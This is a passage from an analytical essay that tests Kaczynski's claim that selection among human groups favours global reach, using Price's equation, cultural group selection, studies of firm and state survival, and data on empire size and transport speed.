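Here *z* is the trait, a group's reach as a fraction of the globe, and *w* is the group's fitness. If growth counts as fitness, *w* is the group's size at the end of a period divided by its size at the start. A bar marks an average, so w̄ is average fitness and Δz̄ is the change in average reach, with each group weighted by its size. The covariance, Cov(*w*,*z*), is the average of *wz* minus the product of the averages of *w* and *z*. It measures selection and is positive when groups with wider reach grow faster. The last term, E(*w*Δ*z*), is the average change in reach within groups, weighted by their growth. Biologists call it the transmission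 term.

Take three groups of equal size.

| Group | Reach (*z*) | Growth factor (*w*) | Share of total size afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 27% |
| B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 30% |
| C | 0.6 | 1.4 | 42% |

Average reach starts at 0.30 and average fitness is 1.1. The average of *wz* is (0.09 + 0.20 + 0.84)/3, or about 0.377, so the covariance is 0.377 − 0.330, or about 0.047. If no group's reach changes, the transmission term is zero and average reach rises by 0.047/1.1, to about 0.34. Now suppose group C's reach falls by 0.1 as it grows, perhaps because its new members are concentrated at home and its leaders neglect distant provinces. The transmission term is then 1.4 × (−0.1)/3, or about −0.047, which exactly cancels the covariance. Average reach stays at 0.30, although selection for reach is as strong as before.

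The result depends on treating growth as fitness. If fitness were measured by counting offspring instead, each group would have left one successor, itself. Every *w* would then be 1, the covariance would be zero, and there would be no selection.

Even in the favourable case, no group has extended its reach. C still covers six-tenths of the globe, and the average has risen only because C is now larger than the others. Selection in this sense can give the widest-reaching groups more weight in the average, but it cannot produce a group with wider reach than any that already exists. When an empire conquers a new province, the increase in its reach belongs to the transmission term. Kaczynski's argument works better if *z* measures a lasting tendency to expand. Selection could then make expansionist groups more common, and they would keep expanding until something stopped them.

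The equation is true by definition and predicts nothing about the next period, when the growth factors may be different. Nettle still finds it useful for distinguishing causes that produce similar trends. He simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five older ones, and recorded how complicated their songs were. He ran three versions, and their graphs of average complexity look almost identical. In the first, singers with simpler songs attracted more learners, so selection made songs simpler. In the second, learners chose their teachers at random but forgot a few details, so songs became simpler without any selection. In the third, learners preferred singers with complicated songs, so selection favoured complexity, but they forgot so much that songs became simpler anyway.

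Kaczynski's evidence for Proposition 5, that empires grew as travel improved, resembles one of these graphs. It would look the same whether expansionist states had outlasted the rest or rulers everywhere had used better roads to govern more land. Nettle also reviews experiments in which people form a chain, each learning a story or a rhythm and passing it to exactly one other person. Every participant has one "descendant", so there can be no selection, yet regular grammar and familiar rhythms soon emerge. Much of the apparent design in culture may therefore come from how people learn and alter things. In genetics the transmission term is usually close to zero, so biologists can normally infer selection from a lasting trend towards better design, but historians cannot.

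### Planning, copying and redesign

The economist Edith Penrose objected in 1952 that biological analogies hide what an economist should explain. She wrote that it was "downright obscurantism" to treat a firm's growth as the unfolding of its genetic nature. People in firms act on purpose, and an innovation is easy to understand as somebody's attempt to solve a problem. Describing it as a chance mutation makes its origin a mystery. Firms also try to change their surroundings, for instance by advertising or lobbying for a new law, rather than only adapting to them.

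Levallois (2011), in *Why Were Biological Analogies in Economics “a Bad Thing”?*, found that Penrose also suspected such analogies of a conservative bias, like that of social Darwinism. Kaczynski distinguished his own view from that doctrine, but anyone who uses selection to explain society can make a subtler mistake by assuming that if an institution has survived, it must have helped its owners to survive. It may have lasted through luck, or because someone powerful protected it.

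Defenders of generalised Darwinism deny that it is an analogy. *In defence of generalized Darwinism* (Aldrich, Hodgson and colleagues, 2008) argues that critics confuse analogy with generalisation and wrongly suppose that the theory reduces society to biology. Firms and hares may both vary, pass on their traits and survive unequally, however little else they have in common, just as gravity acts on both apples and planets despite their differences.

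Hodgson and Knudsen (2006), in *Why we need a generalized Darwinism*, hold that Darwinian principles can apply despite human purposes and the inheritance of acquired traits. A director's plan explains why a company tried something, but when twenty companies plan carefully and three survive, the plans alone do not explain which three. They think Darwinism is always needed to complete the explanation, though they concede in the second half of their title that it "is not enough".

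The reply shows that planning and selection can work together, but not how much each contributes. A director who decides to open offices abroad changes the transmission term in Price's equation. If most global companies arose this way, selection may have done little more than remove companies that planned badly. Copying can weaken selection further. If groups A and B had adopted C's methods and soon matched its reach, all three would now reach widely, but selection would have had no differences in reach left to act on.

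Godfrey-Smith likewise thinks that the more transmission depends on people's intelligence, the less Darwinian the process becomes. But *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation* reports that he sees a role for selection on a middle scale, between individual acts of learning and the long history of a culture. Even when people choose sensibly what to copy, a useful practice has to become common before many people can improve on it. Selection can therefore help build a complex institution, such as a banking system, that no one designed as a whole, although people designed many of its parts.

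### Units of culture and the meaning of selection

In 1970 Lewontin accepted that cultural inheritance could support natural selection. Nearly thirty years later, in *Does Culture Evolve?* (1999), he and the historian Joseph Fracchia argued against treating cultural change as Darwinian. According to *The Value of W, or, Interdisciplinary Engagements on Culture* in the Los Angeles Review of Books, they objected, among other things, to treating something like "the idea of monotheism" as a cultural unit. Jews, Christians and Muslims all believe in one God, but it is far from obvious that they have copies of a single thing, as people with the same blood group have copies of a gene. If the units exist only in the theorist's classification, nobody can count them or measure their fitness.

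He could hold both positions, accepting cultural inheritance in principle while denying that culture comes in pieces that vary and reproduce. The sociologist W. G. Runciman replied in *Culture does evolve* that Darwinian theory can combine general principles with the particular history of a species or a culture. Selection can help explain dinosaurs' teeth, for example, even though an asteroid may have wiped the dinosaurs out.

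The objection is weaker against Kaczynski's argument than against a theory of memes, because he was mostly concerned with organisations. A company has employees, accounts and a legal identity, and we can count how many companies fail each year. The objection does apply to the more loosely defined groups on his list, such as schools of thought and subcultures, and to any religion whose followers disagree about who belongs to it.

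In *The False Allure of Group Selection*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2012) starts from an observation much like Kaczynski's, that some groups are indisputably larger, longer-lived and more influential than others. He thinks it is an illusion that something like natural selection has shaped them. Natural selection can produce an eye without foresight because genes copy themselves, the copying errors are random with respect to their effects, and the errors that increase copying accumulate over many generations. A successful empire becomes bigger or more powerful rather than leaving more copies, and its innovations come from people who were trying to achieve something. Calling its success "natural selection" therefore adds little to saying that it succeeded.

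He also points out that most of the group traits in question are cultural. In a passage quoted by the economist Jason Collins in *Pinker takes on group selection*, Pinker contrasts them with a genetic tendency of individuals to disperse, which could give a whole group a wide geographical range. That would literally be selection for reach. Empires usually spread because of how they organise people, not because their citizens are genetically inclined to disperse.

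Pinker is right that growth and conquest alone do not explain complex design, but that does not show that selection requires replicators exactly like genes. In *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014) distinguish three kinds of model, each a special case of the one before. An evolutionary model tracks changes in how common different items are. In a selectional model, those changes happen because some items are more successful than others, and in a replicative model, the items also spread by copying. Pinker's objections count against replicative models of human groups. Proposition 6 could still stand as a selectional claim, as long as its defenders do not also claim that selection among groups can build intricate adaptations, a power that comes with faithful copying.

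### Cultural group selection

The most developed theory of selection among human groups is cultural group selection. It was proposed to explain why people cooperate in large societies of mostly unrelated strangers, which few other animals do. Suppose a village expects every man to help defend it. A man who hides is safer than his neighbours, so selection within the village favours hiding. But villages where most men hide lose their wars. If the villagers punish anyone who hides, hiding is no longer an advantage, and the custom of defending the village can last long enough for selection to act on differences between villages.

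Such a custom can spread when the victorious village destroys or absorbs its neighbour, when the defeated neighbour copies it, or when people move to the safer village and adopt its ways. The theory concerns culture rather than genes because migration soon makes neighbouring groups genetically alike, but migrants or their children often take up local customs, so the groups can remain culturally distinct.

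Richerson, Baldini and colleagues (2016), in *Cultural Group Selection Plays an Essential Role in Explaining Human Cooperation*, set five requirements for the hypothesis. Culture must work as an inheritance system, and people must transmit the norms behind institutions. Large groups must differ enough for selection to act on them, and they must compete, with cultural differences affecting who wins. Finally, people must show adaptations for cooperation that cultural group selection explains better than its rivals do. If any requirement failed, researchers would have to return to other hypotheses, but Richerson and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports all five.

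Several published commentaries dispute this. Tooby and Cosmides (2016) note that the article begins by calling cultural group selection essential but ends by asking readers only to take it seriously as one basic explanation. They agree that it is possible, but deny that loose, non-quantitative facts about humans show it to be important. Barclay and Krupp (2016), in *The burden of proof for a cultural group selection account*, accept it as plausible but think its supporters have not established its causal role. Lamba (2016), in *The empirical evidence that does not support cultural group selection models*, cites field studies as evidence against it.

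Another commentary raises the problem of incomplete inheritance. Less successful groups usually adopt only some of a more successful group's traits, as when converts to a new religion keep many of their old rites, and selection between groups may not explain why they adopted those traits and not others. Richerson and colleagues defended their position in their response, *Cultural group selection follows Darwin's classic syllogism for the operation of selection*. Partial copying does not refute their position, since a single custom can vary, spread and affect a group's fortunes without the rest of the culture. But it does mean that often only a custom or an institution spreads, while the group that adopts it keeps its own name, rulers and borders.

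The theory therefore gives Kaczynski's argument only limited support. If it is correct, human groups can undergo selection despite the differences between culture and genes. But cultural group selection also occurs when a country copies a conqueror's tax system to stay independent, which limits the conqueror's reach. On this theory, selection favours wide reach only where the customs that help groups win, such as a disciplined bureaucracy, also help them govern distant places, and where rivals are too slow to copy those customs.

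## How strongly does selection act on human groups in practice?

Even if human groups can undergo natural selection, it may be too weak or too slow to shape them. In *Cultural Network Structure*, Robin Hanson lists four conditions for healthy cultural evolution: enough variety among cultures, strong enough selection on them, slow drift within each culture and slow change in the surroundings. The last condition matters a good deal for Proposition 6, because if a custom needs a thousand years to spread and new kinds of transport change its value every fifty, selection will never keep up with the changes.

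### Telling selection from learning, imitation and luck

If half of a country's banks have branches abroad, up from a tenth thirty years ago, more than one process could have produced the rise, as with Nettle's simulated singers. Banks that already had foreign branches may have failed less often than local banks (selection), or local banks may have opened foreign branches because they had tried it and found it profitable (learning) or because they saw a rival prosper (imitation). To tell these apart, a researcher has to follow each bank and record where it operated at the start, whether that changed, and how the bank fared. If most of the rise comes from local banks that opened foreign branches, selection did little. The order in which those banks expanded, and which rivals each was watching, can then help to separate imitation from learning.

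Ruling out luck requires a large sample. Suppose eight of ten international banks survive a crisis, but only six of ten local ones. If reach made no difference and the fourteen survivors were a random draw from the twenty, the international banks would still do at least this well about 31 per cent of the time. With a thousand banks of each kind and the same survival rates, chance would almost never produce such a gap. Looking at the next crisis also helps, because an advantage that came from luck should not last.

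### Small societies

In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (1995), Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson estimated how often groups disappear. They searched ethnographers' reports on New Guinea, where small neighbouring groups often fought, and found enough detail to calculate a rate for five areas. Between about 2 and 31 per cent of groups disappeared per generation, depending on the area. Most members of the groups that disappeared survived. After a serious defeat they took refuge with friends and relatives elsewhere, while successful groups grew and divided.

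From these rates, Soltis, Boyd and Richerson estimated that a custom that helps groups to survive would take roughly 500 to 1,000 years to spread. A simple calculation gives a similar answer. It assumes that a fraction *e* of the groups without the custom die out each generation, that groups with it never die out, and that the survivors fill the empty places in proportion to their numbers. The ratio of groups with the custom to groups without it then grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *e*) each generation. For the custom to go from 10 to 90 per cent of groups, this ratio must rise from 1/9 to 9, or 81-fold. If *e* is 10 per cent, that takes about 42 generations, or just over 1,000 years at 25 years each. If *e* is 20 per cent, it takes about 500 years. Few customs protect a group completely, and one that only halved the risk, from 10 per cent to 5, would take about 2,000 years.

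An extinction rate does not measure selection. A third of all groups could disappear every generation without any selection if luck alone determined which ones had strong neighbours. The calculation assumes that only groups without the custom die out, so it gives the maximum speed of selection by extinction at those rates. Customs can spread faster when people copy successful neighbours.

Researchers use a statistic called F_ST to measure how much neighbouring groups differ. It is the variance between groups as a fraction of the total variance. It is 0 when every group has the same mix of people and 1 when the groups differ and everyone within each group is alike. *Culture Rather than Genes Provides Greater Scope for the Evolution of Large-Scale Human Prosociality* (Bell, Richerson and McElreath, 2009) compared neighbouring populations and found a typical value of about 0.08 for culture,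 based on answers to an international survey of values, and about 0.005 for genes. If two groups are the same size and half of all the people follow a custom, a value of 0.08 means that 36 per cent of one group and 64 per cent of the other follow it. With a value of 0.005, the shares would be 46.5 and 53.5 per cent.

In the simplest models, a custom that puts its followers at a disadvantage within their own group can still spread if the advantage to groups is more than (1 − F_ST)/F_ST times that disadvantage. This ratio is 11.5 for culture and 199 for genes, so selection among groups is much more plausible for culture. A habit of expanding might need a smaller advantage, because settlers and traders often gain personally from it.

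These figures show how much room there is for selection, not how much has taken place. People in neighbouring countries may also answer a survey differently because their incomes or laws differ, rather than because they inherited different customs. Beheim and Bell (2024), in *Why cultural distance can promote – or impede – group-beneficial outcomes*, argue that researchers need to better understand what F_ST means outside simple models in which the effects of cooperation add up. When the value of a behaviour depends on how many others adopt it, differences between groups can help or hinder outcomes that are good for the group.

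*Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* (Handley and Mathew, 2020) tested the theory of cultural group selection more directly, in Kenya. The study recorded the beliefs of 759 people from nine clans in four herding peoples, the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana, and their willingness to cooperate with members of other groups. People were more willing to cooperate with groups whose culture was closer to their own, as the theory predicts. But people may find it easier to deal with those who share their rules, however the rules arose. The study also describes groups at only one time, so it cannot show that groups with particular norms outlasted others. In a commentary on the theory, the anthropologists Mace and Silva call it elegant but question the evidence on how much groups vary and on the effects of competition between them.

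Selection among small societies could therefore shape customs that remain useful for many centuries, such as rules about marriage or who must help in a war. It is much too slow to have adapted any society to the telegraph or the aeroplane. For selection to explain why some modern groups span the globe, it must act much faster on them than it did on villages in New Guinea.

### How companies die

Companies disappear much faster than villages. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, studied more than 25,000 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales and as dead when it stopped reporting them. The half-life of companies, the time in which half of a cohort dies, was typically about ten years in every sector. Their estimates range from 7 to 12 years, and the lowest excludes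 companies that were still alive when the study period ended.

They also found that a company's risk of death hardly depends on its age. A half-life of ten years means a risk of just under 7 per cent a year, and a company listed for thirty years is about as likely to disappear in the next year as one listed for ten. Deaths were somewhat rarer in the first few years after listing, perhaps because companies that have just sold shares have money to keep operating.

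If companies differed greatly and permanently in fitness, this risk would not stay steady, because the weak would die first and the risk among the rest would fall. For example, if half of a cohort had a yearly risk of 15 per cent and the other half 3 per cent, the average risk among survivors would start at 9 per cent and fall below 4 per cent within twenty years. Daepp and colleagues found no such steep fall. It could be hidden if companies also become less adaptable as they age, and there do seem to be more very long-lived companies than a constant risk would produce. Companies that were larger at the start also tended to last longer. Even so, the pattern gives little support to the idea that markets keep a fit minority and steadily remove the rest.

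Mergers and acquisitions caused 45 per cent of the company deaths in these data, while bankruptcy caused 4.5 per cent and liquidation 3.5 per cent, so a death is often not a failure. Buyers sometimes want a company because it is doing well, and its staff and methods may then carry on under another name. An acquisition can extend the buyer's reach, as Kaczynski would expect, but it does not show that the acquired company was unfit. The study also excludes the many small firms that close before they grow enough to sell shares to the public.

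### Whether fitter companies grow

Companies can also undergo selection through growth. Economists who test the principle of "growth of the fitter" usually measure fitness by profit or by productivity (the value a firm adds per worker). This avoids the circular reasoning of calling a firm fit because it grew.

In *Testing the principle of 'growth of the fitter'*, Coad (2007) measured fitness by profit because earlier studies had found that productive firms did not grow much faster than others. Coad followed 9,721 French manufacturers from 1996 to 2002, using a statistical method designed to separate the effect of profit on growth from the effect of growth on profit. Firms with higher past profits later increased their sales and staff more, but their value added grew less. Growth had a strong positive effect on profit, so a correlation between the two could easily be mistaken for evidence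 that profit drives growth.

In *Corporate performances and market selection* (2010), Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues studied large samples of French and Italian firms and found that the more efficient ones earned persistently higher profits. But both efficiency and profit were only weakly related to growth. This counts against the view that competition forces every successful system to expand, since the owners of an efficient firm can apparently take the profits without expanding it.

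Another approach is to split an industry's productivity growth into changes within firms and shifts between them. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, used the formula

ΔΠ = Σ s̄ᵢΔπᵢ + Σ π̄ᵢΔsᵢ

Here Π is the industry's productivity, *πᵢ* is the productivity of firm *i* and *sᵢ* is its share of the industry's workers. The symbol Δ marks the change from one year to the next, and a bar marks the average of the two years. The first sum measures what firms gain by improving, whether by learning or imitation. The second measures the shift of workers between more and less productive firms, much as the covariance in Price's equation measures selection.

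In a hypothetical industry, two furniture makers have equal workforces, one producing £100,000 of value per worker and the other £60,000. The next year they produce £104,000 and £62,000 per worker, and the more productive firm's share of the workers rises from 50 to 52 per cent. The industry's average value per worker rises from £80,000 to £83,840. Improvement within the two firms accounts for £3,020 of the gain (0.51 × 4,000 + 0.49 × 2,000), and the shift of workers accounts for the other £820, or about 21 per cent.

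In practice the shift usually contributes less than that. Dosi and colleagues examined 36,144 manufacturers in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, mostly from 2000 to 2007. In the median industry, shifts between firms contributed 10 per cent of productivity growth in France, 9 per cent in the United States and 6 per cent in Britain. In Germany the figure was −1 per cent, so the shift very slightly favoured less productive firms. Britain and the United States, which have a reputation for freer markets, did not show stronger selection. However, the researchers could not distinguish firms that had closed from those with missing records, so these figures leave out selection through closure, the kind that most resembles natural selection.

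They also found that, in the median industry, productivity explained between 14 per cent (Britain) and 19 per cent (France) of the variation in firms' sales growth. Nearly all of this came from recent changes in productivity rather than its level, so a firm that had long been more productive than its rivals grew little faster as a result. This is a serious problem for an argument from selection, because it depends on lasting differences between firms.

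Even the link with recent changes may be partly an artefact. When a firm's orders jump before it hires more staff, its sales and its value added per worker rise together, even though its methods have not improved. Dosi and colleagues accept that their estimates are, if anything, too high. In *Growth processes of Italian manufacturing firms*, Coad, Rao and Tamagni studied the years 1989 to 1997 and found no strong link between a rise in productivity and later growth in sales, staff or profits.

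These averages may understate the strength of selection if researchers are comparing the wrong firms. Dosi and colleagues point out that a small Fiat does not compete with a Ferrari, although both companies are in the same industry. Within each part of the market, the more efficient firm may well win. They also found signs that selection is stronger among firms with fewer than 250 employees, especially in Britain and the United States. If so, selection is weakest among the large companies that are closest to global reach.

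In *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?*, Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017) tracked the growth and survival of a representative sample of independent American businesses over their first eight years, starting in 2004. More productive firms were more likely to survive, but profitability made no clear difference, and the two together explained only a modest part of the variation in closures. Selection through growth was stronger in services and low-technology industries, and in markets not dominated by a few firms.

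More recent work suggests that the most productive firms may not be the ones that expand most. Using corporate tax records, Yang, Cozzarin and Heinrich (2025) found in *Productivity dispersion and firm growth in Canada* that growth in fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, rose with productivity up to a point and then fell. For each 1 per cent increase in the productivity gap between an industry's firms, the industry's growth was 0.06 percentage points lower.

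None of these studies measured the advantage of wide reach, and productivity may be a poor guide to it. *Scalable versus Productive Technologies* distinguishes productivity, which is how much a firm produces from given inputs, from scalability, which is how well its output keeps up when it expands all its inputs together. Productivity rises with revenue until about the 90th percentile of firms, then drops sharply among the very largest. Scalability keeps rising, and differences in technology explain about two-thirds of the variation in firm size within industries. This is the most encouraging result for Kaczynski, since a company that loses little by expanding can more easily go global. But it does not show that large firms became large by displacing rivals that could not scale.

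The speed of selection depends on how large an advantage is and how long it lasts. If companies with some trait gained 5 per cent a year on the rest, the trait would need about 90 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of the market. For it to spread that far in 25 years, those companies would have to gain about 19 per cent a year. A few innovations may be that valuable, but rivals will try to copy them. Selection among companies can therefore be fast enough to spread a trait that is both very valuable and hard to imitate. For most traits, the evidence suggests that companies change their methods before selection has time to replace them.

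### How states disappear

Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist of international relations, gave selection a central place in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He argued that states must look after themselves because there is no government above them, and that those that do it badly expose themselves to danger. States also copy whatever works for others. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, for example, the other continental powers copied its military staff system. Competition can therefore make states alike without destroying many of them.

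Waltz knew that few states die, and contrasted them with firms. He asked whether the United States, the Soviet Union and Uganda were more likely to exist in a hundred years than Ford, IBM and Shell. States do outlast firms on average, but the Soviet Union, a superpower with worldwide reach, broke up twelve years later, while all three companies are still trading.

In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal studied how states have lost their independence since 1816. About half of the countries that existed that year are gone, many of them through conquest. Since 1945, conquest has very rarely removed a state permanently. One exception is South Vietnam, which North Vietnam absorbed after its victory in 1975. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, an American-led coalition restored the country's independence within seven months. Fazal attributes the change largely to a norm against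 conquest, which the United States has supported. Powerful states still invade others, but they more often replace the government than abolish the country.

She also found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were especially likely to die. Each rival fears that the other will seize the territory first. Poland's position between Germany and the Soviet Union in 1939 was more dangerous than Portugal's, however good either country's institutions were. When location decides which states survive, we can learn little from their deaths about which traits selection favours. There are also far fewer states than companies, so a researcher who controls for location has too few cases left to rule out luck.

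Fazal's evidence is compatible with Waltz's argument, because the threat of defeat can drive imitation even when few states die. But it weakens the case for selection in Kaczynski's sense, in which some systems replace others. Before 1945, conquest could eliminate a state within weeks, so selection could in principle have acted quickly, though often on states' locations rather than their institutions. Since then, states with weak armies and poor administration have usually survived, so selection by elimination has had very little to act on.

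In those same decades, jet aircraft and satellites made worldwide operations much easier. States that acquired global reach in this period mostly built or copied it, rather than outlasting rivals that lacked it. Kaczynski could reply that eighty years is a short time, and that a norm against conquest may collapse when powerful states stop upholding it. Selection among states could then become stronger again, but it would not have caused the reach that states already have.

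## Does faster transport and communication produce larger systems?

If transport and communication limit how far human groups extend, the largest groups should have grown when travel and messages became faster and stayed much the same size in between. Kaczynski contrasted peoples who travelled on foot with the Plains Indians of North America, who had horses and open country and could hold much larger territories. In an appendix, he described the transport and communications of pre-industrial empires. Egypt had the Nile, and Rome had the Mediterranean and its roads. In Persia, relays of riders carried letters along the 1,600-mile Royal Road. China maintained canals and postal relays, the Mongols used pigeons and mounted messengers, and the Incas, who had no horses, posted runners along their roads.

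He also gave cases in which poor transport accompanied limited political control. The Maya had poor long-distance transport and never built a large empire. The Aztecs had runners but no adequate network of roads, and the rainy season probably closed some of their routes. They could make conquered peoples pay taxes and supply troops and labour, but they controlled little else and faced frequent revolts.

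Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, puts the Inca empire at 2.0 million square kilometres in 1527 and the Aztec empire at 0.22 million in 1520. Both peoples sent messages on foot, so a faster means of travel cannot explain the ninefold difference. The Incas' roads and relay stations may explain much of it, but those were products of organisation. Charlemagne had horses but ruled a smaller area than the Incas, at 1.2 million square kilometres.

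### How far an order can travel

Suppose a ruler's orders must reach the frontier within 14 days. If messengers cover 30 kilometres a day, the frontier can be at most 420 kilometres from the capital, and a circular empire of that radius covers about 0.55 million square kilometres, roughly the size of mainland France. At 250 kilometres a day, the radius is 3,500 kilometres and the area is about 38 million square kilometres. Messages that travel about eight times as fast allow an empire nearly seventy times as large, because area grows with the square of the radius. If travel speed is what limits an empire's size, even a modest improvement could therefore have a large effect.

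Marchetti and Ausubel propose this limit in *Quantitative Dynamics of Human Empires*. They fitted S-shaped growth curves to twenty empires and concluded that expansion stops when the frontier is 14 days from the capital by the fastest transport available. They explain this by saying that people keep submitting to a chief only if he renews his authority once every lunar month, which leaves 14 days to travel each way. They trace the monthly rhythm to prehistoric men competing for women whose fertility followed the moon, and admit this is a "daring anthropological leap".

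The limit does not fit the Persian empire, which ought to illustrate it best. Persian couriers reportedly rode the 1,600 miles between Sardis and Susa in a week, or about 370 kilometres a day. In 14 days they could have gone more than 5,000 kilometres, and a circle of that radius covers over 80 million square kilometres. The empire levelled off at about 5 million square kilometres, the area of a circle with a radius of only 1,300 kilometres, which a courier could ride in four days. Messages to places far from the main road took longer, up to 15 days for the remotest. But an army marching 30 kilometres a day would have needed six weeks to cover 1,300 kilometres. If slow travel did stop the Persians from expanding, the problem was probably moving troops and supplies rather than letters.

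Britain, Russia and Spain, three of the four largest empires in Marchetti and Ausubel's table, broke the rule. Britain and Spain governed their distant territories through viceroys, who could make many decisions without waiting for instructions, while much of Siberia obeyed the tsar only in name. Marchetti and Ausubel regard viceroys as a weak and dangerous substitute for central control. They say that Britain did not run an empire by their definition, though its 38.5 million square kilometres is the largest area in their table. With exceptions this large, the rule is little help in explaining what limits the largest systems.

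Fast transport was also often a result of expansion. Marchetti and Ausubel say that the tsar built the Trans-Siberian Railway so that messengers and soldiers could reach Vladivostok in 14 days. Russia held about three-quarters of its peak area by 1800, a century before trains could make that journey. The United States reached the Pacific in the 1840s, but the railway did not join its coasts until 1869. Kaczynski himself remarked that the old empires "actively created" rapid transport if they did not already have it. If so, the presence of good roads in large empires does not show that roads made the empires large, because rulers may have conquered distant provinces for other reasons and then built roads to keep them.

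### Five thousand years of empires

Kaczynski cited the political scientist Rein Taagepera when he conceded that organisation, as well as transport and communication, limits the size of empires. In *Size and Duration of Empires*, Taagepera (1978) measured areas on historical atlas maps and listed the three largest empires at regular intervals from 3000 BC, with an expected error of about 10 per cent. The table below combines some of his figures with the fastest means of sending detailed messages long distances at the time. The last area comes from his later article.

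| Date | Largest empire or state | Area (million km²) | Fastest long-distance messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1300 BC | Egypt | 1.0 | Single riders and boats |
| 500 BC | Persia | 5.5 | Relays of riders |
| AD 750 | Islamic Caliphate | 11 | Relays of riders |
| 1300 | Mongol Empire | 24 | Relays of riders |
| 1850 | British Empire | 23 | Ships, with the telegraph on some land routes |
| 1925 | British Empire | 34 | Telegraph cables and radio |
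| 1975 | Soviet Union | 22.5 | Satellites |
| 1991 | Russia | 17.1 | Satellites and early internet |

The first step supports Kaczynski. Before 700 BC no empire exceeded 1.3 million square kilometres, a radius of about 650 kilometres. Taagepera estimated that messengers without relays covered at most 100 kilometres a day, so control faded about a week's travel from the centre. By 600 BC the Medes ruled about 3 million square kilometres from what is now Iran. The Persians took over their empire, introduced relay stations, and ruled 5.5 million square kilometres by 500 BC.

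Taagepera thought this was due both to relays and to the Persians' way of delegating power to governors, called satraps, without letting them become independent princes. He concluded that this delegation had lengthened the range of control in days of travel as well as in kilometres. He later described how the Chinese divided authority in each province among three officials, who watched one another, and how rulers moved officials around before they could build up local support. Techniques like these let an empire grow without faster transport. They also make it hard to isolate the effect of transport, because an empire's maximum size at any travel speed depends on how well its rulers deal with disloyal governors.

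After the Persians, the size of the largest empire no longer tracked the speed of communication. The largest empire more than quadrupled in area between 500 BC and 1300, although the fastest messages still went by relays of riders. European empires then spread across the oceans. Taagepera thought that they conquered other peoples faster than those peoples could acquire European technology, and noted that long-distance messages hardly sped up until the telegraph. In his abstract, he nevertheless attributes the jump in size around 1600 to a "communication speed revolution", which his own account of the period does not support.

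The British Empire did grow during the age of the telegraph, from 23 million to 34 million square kilometres. Since then, transport and communication have improved more than in all earlier history. A traveller who averages 60 kilometres an hour day and night can cover half the Earth's circumference, about 20,000 kilometres, in 14 days, so aircraft put the whole world within Marchetti and Ausubel's 14-day limit generations ago. Yet Russia, the largest state today, is half the size of the British Empire at its peak and smaller than the Mongol Empire was.

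The size of one record-breaking empire is partly an accident, so Taagepera also calculated an "effective number" of states, which takes account of them all. If *A* is the world's land area and *Aᵢ* the area of state *i*, the effective number is

N = A² / ΣAᵢ²

Ten states with equal areas of land have an effective number of 10. If one of them held 91 per cent of the land and the others 1 per cent each, the effective number would be about 1.2. The world's effective number fell from perhaps a million before the first states to 9 in 1925, then rose to 19 by 1990 and 24 by 1995.

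Taagepera repeated the calculation with people instead of land and found a different pattern. The effective number fell to about 5 around AD 100 and has shown no lasting downward trend since. It was about 5 again after 1800 and had risen to 15 by 1995. China held about 35 per cent of humanity in AD 200, 37 per cent in 1800 and 21 per cent in 1995. Much of the later growth in area came from deserts, steppe and tundra where few people lived. Kaczynski's claim concerned geographical reach, so this does not contradict it directly, but formal control of nearly empty land is weak evidence that an organisation can act effectively there.

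Historians also argue about the areas. *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera's Lists of Largest Empires* (2020), a post on the history blog Book and Sword, points out that people often count Rome and Byzantium as one long-lived empire but each Chinese dynasty as a new one. A companion post, *A Correction on Lists of Empires*, describes how later researchers copied the figures from one another and changed some without explanation. These problems affect the lifetimes of empires more than the broad trend in their size, since no plausible correction would make Bronze Age Egypt as large as the Caliphate.

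Kaczynski's argument requires that wide reach help a system survive or grow, so it matters how long large states last. Taagepera found that the median large state, in a sample of 78, spent 130 years at more than half its greatest size. That median has not risen or fallen in five thousand years, though it should have risen if expansion had gradually selected for sturdier empires. He also saw no sign that larger states lasted longer. States that expanded slowly lasted somewhat longer than those that expanded fast, but the link is weak. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) finds that lifetimes follow an exponential distribution with a typical time of 300 years, which means that the risk of collapse is the same at every age, much as it is for companies. The sample includes only large states, however, so it cannot show whether they did better or worse than small ones.

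### War and the horse

War may have contributed more than communication to the growth of large empires. *Evolution of Complex Hierarchical Societies* calls competition between groups, including war, "a major selection force" for larger groups, since bigger armies tend to win. In a society where everyone is equal and cooperation depends on people knowing one another, the human brain limits the group's size. To raise a larger army, the society needs another way to hold together, such as a hierarchy of chiefs. This theory gives a reason for expansion, which Kaczynski left out.

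Peter Turchin, an ecologist who turned to the mathematical study of history, tested the idea with Thomas Currie and others in *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (2013). They divided Africa and Eurasia into squares of 100 by 100 kilometres and simulated the period from 1500 BC to AD 1500. Each farming square began as an independent community. Communities fought their neighbours, and the winners could annex the losers and impose their own institutions. The institutions that hold large societies together were hard to maintain, so communities tended to lose them unless war favoured those that kept them. The researchers assumed that war was most intense near the Eurasian steppe, where people first rode horses into battle, and that it intensified elsewhere as chariots and cavalry spread.

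They then compared where large states arose in the simulation with where they arose in history. The simulation accounted for 65 per cent of the variation. When they left out the spread of military technology, the figure fell to 16 per cent. This is some of the best evidence that selection among groups helped to produce large states, because the simulated states grew by defeating and absorbing others. It is not decisive, since a different mechanism could have produced a similar map.

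In a later study, *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (2022), Turchin and colleagues used historical records from many parts of the world to compare 17 possible causes of growth in the scale and complexity of societies. These causes represented theories about farming, class conflict, religion, public goods and war. The best-supported combination was more productive agriculture and new military technology, above all iron weapons and cavalry in the first millennium BC.

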